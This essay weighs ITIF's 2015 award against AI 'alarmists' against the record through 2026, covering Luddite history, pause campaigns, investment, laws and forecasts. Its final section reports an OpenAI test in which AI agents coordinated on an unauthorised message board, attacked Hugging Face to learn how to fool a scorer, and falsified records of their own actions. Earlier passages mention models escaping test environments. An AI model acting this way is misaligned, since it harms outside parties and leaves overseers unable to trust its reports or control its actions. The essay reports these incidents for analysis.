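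Perelman's judgement is more convincing if he meant influence. None of the reports mentions a legislator, funding agency or company that responded to the award, and journalists kept quoting Musk on demons. ITIF (2019) recalled in a guide to the public backlash against technology that his remark had "made news around the world". Some later articles still mentioned the award. Control Global's *Scientists rank the 10 most overhyped AI nightmare scenarios* repeated ITIF's wording for readers in industrial automation later in 2016. An essay in Fortune (2023) brought up the nomination of Hawking, Musk and Gates while explaining that the original Luddites had been skilled users of technology and that questioning a technology doesn't mean rejecting it.

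## Whether the word "Luddite" fitted the people named

Most journalists who covered the award thought it absurd to call Elon Musk a Luddite, but few defined the word. It can mean the historical machine-breakers or, in ITIF's broader definition, anyone who seeks to hold back new technologies. Atkinson's charge in January 2016 that Musk and Hawking had helped such people was weaker than calling them Luddites in either sense. Someone can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

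### The machine-breakers

Ned Ludd was probably a legend, though ITIF described him as an Englishman who had led a movement to destroy mechanised looms. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) retells the story, in which Ludd was an apprentice who knitted stockings too loosely. When someone told him to "square his needles" (adjust his knitting frame), he flattened its workings with a hammer. From 1811, workers in several trades signed threatening letters with his name.

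The original Luddites were living through a depression. The economic war with Napoleon had closed export markets, and two poor harvests had raised food prices. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began, employers were cutting piece rates. Some were also making cheap stockings out of flat cloth from wide frames, which took less skill than the traditional kind. Knitters had long used wide frames for other goods without dispute. When a crowd broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811, it smashed his wide frames and furniture but spared his standard frames. The knitters also negotiated, and after some employers agreed to pay more, the workers published a list of the firms that had signed, implying that those firms' property was safe.

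In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) called this method "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters were scattered across many villages and had no strike fund, so it was hard to keep everyone from working during a dispute. Breaking the frames solved that problem. Hobsbawm concluded that such attacks showed no special hostility to machines.

His conclusion does not hold for Yorkshire. The croppers there, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked shearing frames because they understood that the machines would destroy their trade. Randall describes that conflict as much more directly one of "man versus machine", and he identifies resistance to labour-saving technology as the one thing all the Luddites had in common. The popular meaning of "Luddite" therefore has some basis. Randall does object to the suggestion that the resistance was blind and unthinking,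 which he blames on Victorian pride in industry.

In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson conceded that the Luddites' hostility to the new industry may have been backward-looking. He still wanted to rescue them from "the enormous condescension of posterity", because their aims made sense in the lives they were living. In a passage that Loeb quoted against ITIF, Thompson wrote that they were contesting the employer's freedom to destroy the customs of a trade, whether with machinery or by beating down wages.

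The government responded with 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Frame-breaking already carried up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony, and in March 1812 Parliament made it punishable by death. Randall found that the new law was as ineffective for prosecutors as the old one. Informers had warned the town clerk of Nottingham that they would stop helping if their evidence could hang a man. The authorities still hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Three of them had murdered a mill owner.

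Hardly any of this resembles what Musk and Hawking did. AI did not threaten their livelihoods, and they were not bargaining with anyone. Some of ITIF's other targets were much closer to the stocking knitters. Taxi drivers who opposed ride-sharing, and car dealers protected from Tesla by several states, were defending a trade and its rules against a cheaper competitor. The best parallel in the AI industry's history is probably the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on how studios could use AI. The writers cared about pay and credit and did not object to the technology in general.

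### The record in 2015

ITIF's definition depends on what a person *seeks*, so the natural test is what the people it named were trying to bring about. In January 2015 Musk gave FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quoted his reason: leading researchers had said AI safety was important, and "I agree with them". CSER (2015) reported that most of the money was for technical AI research, and the rest was for related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. Musk also helped fund a £1 million grant to two institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) said the grant would make Bostrom's institute the world's largest working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people.

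These grants paid for safety research, whereas OpenAI set out to build AI. The Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), a copy of the founding statement of 11 December, lists Musk and the investor Sam Altman as OpenAI's co-chairs and research engineers and scientists as its founding members. Their goal, in the words Price quoted, was to "advance digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity.

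The $1 billion pledged to OpenAI is weaker evidence against the label than it looks. The pledge came from several donors, and the founders expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Russell and Tegmark called it arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history and said that Musk had invested a large share. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that Musk had given less than $45 million in total and other donors a little over $90 million. Musk's contribution was still large for someone accused of trying to hold AI back. Tesla, which he ran, had also released Autopilot, software that steers a car on the motorway, in October 2015.

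Musk and Hawking both signed the July letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, so they did want to stop one new technology. It is unclear from ITIF's definition whether opposing a single technology makes someone a Luddite. If it does, both men were Luddites, but so is anyone who supports the ban on nerve gas. The weapons campaign was also a separate nominee, so it cannot justify the award that the "alarmists" won.

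In other passages ITIF defined the term more narrowly. Its 2015 introduction described neo-Luddites as people who want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change", and the previous year's report, as quoted by Loeb, attributed to all of them a "general longing for a simpler life from the past". Some people do fit this description and accept the name. In The Conversation in 2023, Maynard mentioned the psychologist Chellis Glendinning, who published notes towards a "Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in 1990, and a club of New York teenagers who carry flip phones and read paper books. Musk, who wants to settle Mars, clearly does not fit the description.

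On the evidence available in December 2015, ITIF's definition of "Luddite" did not fit Musk's or Hawking's position on AI. Bostrom was a harder case because his book had proposed, as a general principle, slowing down dangerous technologies.

### From research to prohibition

FLI's demands changed considerably over the next ten years. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published the pause letter, which called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but said they were not asking for a pause in AI development generally. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

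In October 2025 FLI went further with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Bengio and Russell signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning. People who agree on little else also signed, including Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

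The best-known people in the dispute of 2015 responded to these calls quite differently:

| Person | Ban on autonomous weapons, 2015 | Six-month pause, 2023 | Prohibition of superintelligence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Stephen Hawking | Signed | Died in 2018 | Died in 2018 |
| Bill Gates | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Steve Wozniak | Signed | Signed | Signed |
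| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Max Tegmark | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Anyone who signed in 2023 or 2025 wanted to hold back the introduction of a new technology, at least for a time. Russell said that the 2025 proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures. He has a point, since regulators keep new medicines off the market on similar terms. But a drug company knows roughly which trials it has to run, whereas nobody has specified what would count as scientific consensus about superintelligence. The prohibition could therefore last indefinitely, and it is hard to see how its supporters would not be Luddites under ITIF's definition.

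Later events give some support to ITIF's suspicion about where the warnings would lead. In December 2015 Russell and Tegmark wrote that their movement wanted to ensure that AI research continued, but less than eight years later both were asking for part of it to stop. Nate Soares, who had told ITIF's panel that the call was not to stop doing AI, went further. In September 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Atkinson was wrong about what the panellists he accused of Luddism were advocating at the time, but he was close to right about what Soares later advocated.

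Russell, Tegmark and Soares had argued that safety research should start early so that the answers would be ready before the machines were. By 2023 the machines were improving quickly and, in their view, the answers were not ready. A call to wait follows naturally from that position, so the change does not show that anyone was hiding a wish for a ban in 2015. Someone could hold the same position and still be enthusiastic about AI that people know how to control. ITIF's definition does not distinguish between wanting a technology delayed until it is safe and never wanting it at all.

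### The companies they built

Musk's record is the most contradictory, because he has spent far more effort on building AI than on stopping it. He registered the company xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before FLI published the letter asking for a pause. When he introduced the company in July, he said that he would pause really advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November, and in 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 NVIDIA AI chips. Six months without more powerful models from OpenAI would have helped a newcomer catch up, so his signature may have been partly self-interested. But he had voiced the same fears since 2014, long before he had a rival chatbot to sell, so he probably did not invent them for the purpose.

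OpenAI's history strengthens the case against the label. Musk has said that he wanted OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because he thought Google's founders cared too little about safety, so his fear of AI was one of the reasons the company existed. He left its board in 2018, and in November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which set off a race among the largest technology firms. Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

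This also bears on Atkinson's weaker charge. If the warnings are judged by their effects on other people, the engineers and investors they drew into AI have to count as well as any legislators they scared off. That is little comfort to the people who gave the warnings, because they seem to have sped up the technology they feared.

Gates is the clearest example of someone who was alarmed about AI but did not try to obstruct it. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But a month earlier he had told Reuters that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, and Microsoft, which he co-founded, was OpenAI's largest investor. He was still as much an "alarmist" as before, but no version of ITIF's definition of "Luddite" fits him.

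In October 2016 Hawking opened a new AI research centre at Cambridge, paid for by the Leverhulme grant that Russell and Tegmark had mentioned, and said that AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". Apart from the weapons ban, he asked mainly for research. He died in March 2018, before the later letters, so nobody can know whether he would have signed them.

Bostrom, whose 2014 book came closest to recommending delay, became more worried about the opposite mistake. He said in 2023 that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, and that public fear might go too far. Wozniak, by contrast, has asked for AI to be held back more consistently than any other celebrity whom reporters associated with the award.

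## Whether the warnings reduced support for AI

ITIF predicted that talk of an AI catastrophe would frighten the public and policymakers and so hold the technology back. This could happen if investors put less money into AI, governments spent less on research, or legislators and courts restricted what developers may do.

### Private investment

The table shows worldwide corporate investment in AI, including private funding rounds, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. The figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

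| Year | Investment (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 |
| 2015 | 25.4 |
| 2017 | 53.7 |
| 2019 | 103.3 |
| 2021 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 581.7 |

The total for 2025 was about 23 times the total for 2015. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. By 2025, AI data centres could draw 29.6 gigawatts, which Stanford HAI compares to the peak demand of New York state.

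AI investment fell in 2022 and 2023. Two thirds of the fall came in 2022, when rising interest rates were depressing technology investment in general and before FLI published its pause letter in March 2023. About three quarters of the fall in 2023 was in mergers and acquisitions. Investment then recovered and more than doubled in 2025, while the warnings intensified.

Russell and Tegmark had already used this kind of argument in December 2015, when they wrote that AI had enjoyed "more investment than ever before" since the debate intensified. It is a good answer to anyone who expected funding to collapse, but it does not quite refute ITIF, which said in January 2016 that panic could discourage "more robust" investment. Investment can grow and still be lower than it would have been without the warnings. If the warnings had cut investment in 2025 by a tenth, the loss would be about $65 billion,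 more than the whole world invested in 2017, and the table would look much the same.

Investment growth sped up after the warnings, from about 32 percent a year between 2013 and 2015 to about 42 percent a year between 2015 and 2019. This is only a rough test of the warnings' effect, because two years is a short baseline and deep learning was improving rapidly at the same time, which probably mattered far more to investors than Musk's statements. A better test would compare AI with equally promising technologies that nobody called an existential threat, or compare investors who had heard the warnings with similar investors who had not. No such study has turned up.

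The warnings could also have increased investment. Fear of AI helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and an investor who hears that a technology could overpower humanity may conclude that it will be worth a lot of money. In 2025, 28 funding rounds of more than $1 billion each made up a large share of private investment, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in one of them. The people who make such deals know the industry well and do not need the public's approval, so a fearful public has few direct ways to stop them.

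The cancelled data-centre projects that ITIF complained about in October 2026 are the clearest case of public hostility costing the industry money. But people who fight a data centre near their homes usually complain about electricity bills, water and noise, and they would have those complaints even if nobody had ever mentioned superintelligence.

### Federal research money

Atkinson worried most about public research budgets. An early indication of the US government's response came in October 2016, nine months after the award, when the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The White House knew of the warnings, since the report cited both FLI's 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico and a survey of experts that Bostrom had co-written. The report still recommended a steady increase in AI research, with an emphasis on basic and long-term work. It also noted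 that business leaders, technologists and economists had called for more government money. Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economist, said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]".

The officials took the possibility of general AI seriously enough to recommend that the government watch for milestones toward it. This recommendation is close to what ITIF's Omaar proposed in 2023, and it took nothing away from research. Most commenters thought broad regulation of AI research would be inadvisable at the time.

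The same authors put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015. During Trump's first term, the White House reported growth of more than 40 percent since that year. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), agencies spent about $3.9 billion in fiscal year 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025.

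These figures suggest that spending almost quadrupled in ten years, but the comparison is rough. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, explains that the government changed how it counts AI research from the 2020 budget onwards. NITRD also earlier gave about $3.0 billion for 2024, nearly $1 billion less than the newer total. Spending still very probably rose by much more than inflation. At ITIF's panel in June 2015, Atkinson had asked for AI research spending to double or triple, and by these figures it more than tripled.

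President Trump's budget request for 2026 looks more like what ITIF predicted. It included $2.8 billion for AI research, a third less than the year before. That cut was much steeper than the 6 percent cut to federal research as a whole reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

But fear of AI is a poor explanation for the reduction. The request for all federal computing and networking research also fell by a third, and programmes devoted mainly to AI lost only 22 percent. About two thirds of the AI reduction came from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, where the administration wanted large cuts to many kinds of computing research. The council attributed the lower figures to a search for savings and to the tendency of actual spending to exceed requests, and did not mention any danger from AI.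 The 2026 figure is only a request, so it does not show what agencies spent. Scientific American (2026) reported that in January 2026 the president's science adviser pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in science while telling Congress that federal research funding overall would fall in 2027.

As with private investment, federal funding might have grown faster without the warnings. In 2021 a national commission set up by Congress recommended raising non-defence AI research funding to $32 billion a year by 2026, and the government came nowhere near that. The most likely causes of the shortfall are ordinary budget politics and a belief that companies would pay for the work themselves. White House officials had already called the private sector the main source of progress in 2016, and they were right about the scale. Stanford HAI counted $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from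 2013 to 2024, whereas private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 alone.

To show that the warnings helped reduce support for AI, ITIF would need to identify a legislator who voted against research funding because of them, or a programme that lost funding after a hearing on the dangers of AI. It named neither in 2015, and no example has turned up since.

### Laws and lawsuits

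There is more evidence for ITIF's prediction about restriction. In a poll that FLI published in October 2025, three quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, and they preferred oversight like that for medicines to industry self-regulation. FLI campaigns for such regulation, so its choice of questions may be biased. Wanting regulation is also different from opposing a technology, since most people want the government to test medicines and are glad that medicines exist.

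State legislators have acted on similar concerns. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the audit requirement as a first for any state.

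The warnings almost certainly contributed to these three laws. California's legislators defined catastrophic risks as single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control. Three months before the governor signed the law, experts he had commissioned to study AI policy warned of "irreversible harms". Legislators were therefore acting on dangers that experts had described but that had mostly not happened yet, as ITIF had said frightened legislators would.

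But the laws are much milder than ITIF's talk of lost progress suggests. They require developers to publish, report and submit to audits, but do not require anyone to stop building anything. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

They are also a small part of state legislation on AI. Stanford HAI counted fewer than 10 state laws mentioning AI in 2020 and 150 in 2025. Many of the prominent ones dealt with existing harms, such as sexual deepfakes, discrimination in hiring and housing, and chatbots that mishandle suicidal users. Montana's legislators, by contrast, created a "right to compute", which limits how far the state can restrict the use of computers and AI.

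The federal government first moved towards restricting AI and then away from it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of advanced models to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that December he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress heard from 131 witnesses on AI in 2023, up from 18 the year before, but by November 2026 it had passed no general AI regulation. The increase came after both the release of ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, so it is hard to say which caused it.

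On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and quoted company leaders, including Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, on AI's potential to destroy civilisation.

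This lawsuit is probably the closest anyone has come to doing what ITIF feared. Opponents of AI development believed the warnings of one of the "luminaries" of 2015 and used them to try to stop the technology, including at his own company. However, the court had not ruled by early December, and the lawsuit alone is not evidence of what the government will do.

Besides relying on warnings, the plaintiffs described incidents in which AI models had escaped testing environments and attacked government websites. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that such incidents, including a July break-in at another AI company by OpenAI's system, had sharpened public fears. These incidents are much better evidence than the Flash Crash for Russell and Tegmark's point that failures could damage confidence in AI.

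State governments have sued mainly over harm to users, an objection that doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had given information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm, and caused addiction among young people. In October, eight more states alleged that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others.

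Yet the remedies the states asked for go well beyond these harms. Florida wanted the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states wanted to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure they were aligned with human values. A chatbot can give a teenager dangerous advice without improving itself, so the second demand seems to come from the debate about catastrophe. The warnings probably influenced what the states asked for, even though the visible harms gave them a reason to sue.

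After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until those models had additional safeguards. This pause restricts AI development more directly than any of the three state laws. OpenAI's statement does not make clear how much the lawsuits, the July break-in or older fears about AI contributed to the decision.

### What warnings do to opinions

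Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from that of other news. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 people each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

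The warnings made people slightly more worried. On a five-point scale, people who read about existential threats rated AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. On a ten-point scale, the difference was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

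Participants thought that both immediate harms and benefits from AI were more likely than an existential catastrophe. The warnings did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which was the effect the experiments were meant to test.

This modestly supports ITIF's claim that doomsday talk frightens the public, though a quarter of a point is a small effect. Five headlines in one sitting are also much less exposure than ten years of news coverage. Repeated warnings could have a larger effect, or the effect of each one could fade within days.

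*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a larger change after a longer exposure. It surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. This pattern fits Atkinson's view that the public was easy to scare because it understood AI poorly. But these people had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than most, and the survey had no control group.

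Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want more public engagement with AI policy, so they had reason to hope that campaigns warning of extinction would work. They concluded that these campaigns had not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

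None of this research settles whether warnings reduce support for AI research. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI governance and a petition for responsible development, but they left those answers out of their main results. Support for research funding is not among the 19 outcomes they list. Someone who becomes more worried about AI might want the government to spend less on AI, or more on making it safe. Atkinson's argument was also about legislators, who control research budgets and may react differently from people who answer online surveys. Researchers could test this directly by showing the warnings to some legislators or their staff but not to others, then asking both groups how much the government should spend on AI research.

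## Whether the worry was premature

ITIF called the worry premature because it thought fully autonomous machines were "more like a century than a decade" away, and said this should not be open to debate. Atkinson added in 2016 that people would keep control of such machines because they would build only ones that were largely safe. Eleven years later, there is evidence on both claims.

### What researchers expected at the time

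Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013, which asked when there would be an even chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, and the median answer was 2040. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and who may have taken the idea more seriously than most.

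The poll also went to the hundred most cited living AI researchers. The 29 who replied were a little more cautious, with median estimates of 2050 for an even chance and 2024 for a 10 percent chance.

Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom thought these forecasts put too little weight on later dates. Russell had answered in Etzioni's survey that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. So two of the leading "alarmists" disagreed with ITIF about the date much less than the award implied.

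*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016, a few months after the award, and received 352 replies, a response rate of 21 percent. Its milestone was harder to reach than Müller and Bostrom's, because unaided machines would have to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years and a 10 percent chance within nine.

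Grace and colleagues asked some of the respondents when machines could take over every occupation, and the forecast for an even chance was 122 years. That was 77 years longer than the forecast for machines doing every task. The two questions are logically similar, so the wording evidently mattered a great deal. Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, and those with North American degrees expected it in 74.

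ITIF's estimate was therefore within the range of expert opinion and close to the 122-year forecast. It also had earlier support from a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, where 100 of the 123 people who answered said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. But ITIF was wrong to say the matter should not be debatable. Experts disagreed by many decades, and their combined forecasts gave a real chance that human-level AI would arrive within about ten years.

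### Forecasts and capabilities in 2026

Researchers have since brought their dates forward. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which repeated the 2016 question about every task, found that the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of doing them all had barely moved by 2022, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey it was 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast for every occupation also moved forward, but only to 2116.

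The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. The panel considered a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

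Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40 percent chance that it will happen by 2050 and a 20 percent chance that it will not happen this century. These forecasts give some support to ITIF's view of the date, though the panel was forecasting something narrower than a machine that can do all human work.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", much sooner. Digg reported in November 2026 that he provisionally put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65 percent. He means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, which reported his earlier, lower estimate. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

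These definitions explain only part of the gap between Legg and the panel, since an agent could match a typical person long before it beat the best tenth of lawyers and engineers. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Legg's colleague, expects AGI with human-level ability across a broad range of cognition within two to three years. Both men work for a company that sells AI, which is a reason to treat their optimism with some care.

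But optimists in the industry have recently been better forecasters than most. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders only a little faster.

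The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous questions. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, and Live Science reported that month that a computer had checked the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, also with a computer-checked proof.

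Respondents to a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take about 43 years to prove publishable theorems routinely and autonomously, including choosing what to prove. AI systems have made most of that progress in ten years, although VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Mathematics may be a favourable case for AI, because a computer can check a proof and a system can learn from many attempts. Forecasters have done better in other areas. According to Todd, most correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. However, those forecasters tended to expect human-level machines by 2040, so their accuracy gives little support to anyone who thinks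 a century more likely.

ITIF did not define "full autonomy", and nobody has yet built a machine that does everything people can do, so the estimate could still prove right. By late 2026, though, it looks far too confident, and a government that had planned on having a century would have had to revise its plans by now.

### From a date to a decision

In the passage Gizmodo quoted, ITIF wrote that because such machines were a long way off, it was "therefore premature" to worry. That does not follow from the date alone. In June 2015, ITIF reported that its own panel's estimates ranged from 5 to 150 years. If arrival were equally likely in any year of that range, the midpoint would be 77.5 years, which is more like a century than a decade. Yet the chance of arrival within 30 years would be (30 − 5)/(150 − 5), or about 17 percent.

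The example assumes that every year is equally likely, which nobody on the panel proposed. It shows only that there can be a considerable chance of an early arrival even when the average date is distant. Someone could accept ITIF's date and still want to start work on safety straight away.

How urgent that work is depends on how long it will take. Under the same assumption, these are the chances that the machines would arrive before the research was finished:

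| Length of the research | Start now | Start in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% | 14% |
| 15 years | 7% | 21% |
| 30 years | 17% | 31% |
| 60 years | 38% | 52% |

Waiting 20 years adds about 14 percentage points to the risk in every row. But people with a five-year project could avoid that added risk without starting now if they could see the machines coming five years ahead. Five years' warning would not be enough for a 30-year project, and Russell and Tegmark thought that the hardest questions might take decades to answer.

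Whether to start early also depends on the cost. Suppose starting now means spending an extra $50 million a year for 20 years, or $1 billion in total, which is far more than the $25 million in grants from Musk and the Leverhulme Trust. Suppose also that only one late finish in a hundred leads to a disaster that the research would have prevented. Starting early then lowers the chance of disaster by 14 percent of 1 percent, or about one in 700. That is worth $1 billion if the disaster would cost more than roughly $700 billion, about 1 percent of the world's economic output in 2015.

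These numbers are invented, but they show why it is easy to justify a small research budget and much harder to justify a long halt to AI. If a halt cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by the same amount, the disaster would have to cost about $700 trillion to justify it, or more than nine years of the world's output. Extinction would presumably cost that much, but few other disasters would. Atkinson had agreed at the panel that safety work should be happening, so his position on research was closer to this result than to ITIF's claim that worrying was premature.

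ITIF's best reply is that early research may be wasted because the design of future AI is unknown. Müller and Bostrom's poll offers some support for this. They also asked respondents which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. About 40 percent chose neural networks, the method behind today's leading systems, and a third chose methods that were then completely unknown. Someone who started work on safety in 2013 could easily have chosen the wrong kind of AI to study.

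Many researchers seem to have found this reply convincing. Grace and colleagues showed respondents an extract from Russell's argument about the risks of highly advanced AI. Seventy percent thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. ITIF could have cited this result in support of its view if the survey had existed in December 2015. Still, 48 percent of respondents wanted society to give safety work in general a higher priority, and only 12 percent wanted it to have a lower one.

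If nine tenths of the early work were useless, the disaster in the example would have to cost about $7 trillion to justify the same spending. That is still less than a tenth of one year's output, so waste alone does not rule out a modest budget. The objection is stronger if the same money would achieve much more later, when researchers can experiment on the actual systems. In that case, saving most of the money might be better.

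Early safety work has had mixed results. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, published a way of training neural networks using people's judgements of the networks' behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT more helpful and less offensive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute said in 2020 that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Christiano's method probably succeeded partly because his group had worked with the kind of system that companies went on to build.

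Fewer researchers would now call the worry premature. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

### Whether people build only what is safe

Atkinson's claim about control did not depend on the date, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the best-documented test of it so far.

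OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and faults in the test made some of their tasks impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

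Two of the investigators worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records, and they warned that these systems were often unreliable.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. They believed the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the approved way, but OpenAI had never switched that check on. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Some also falsified parts of the records of their own actions, though the cases the investigators found were all small tests.

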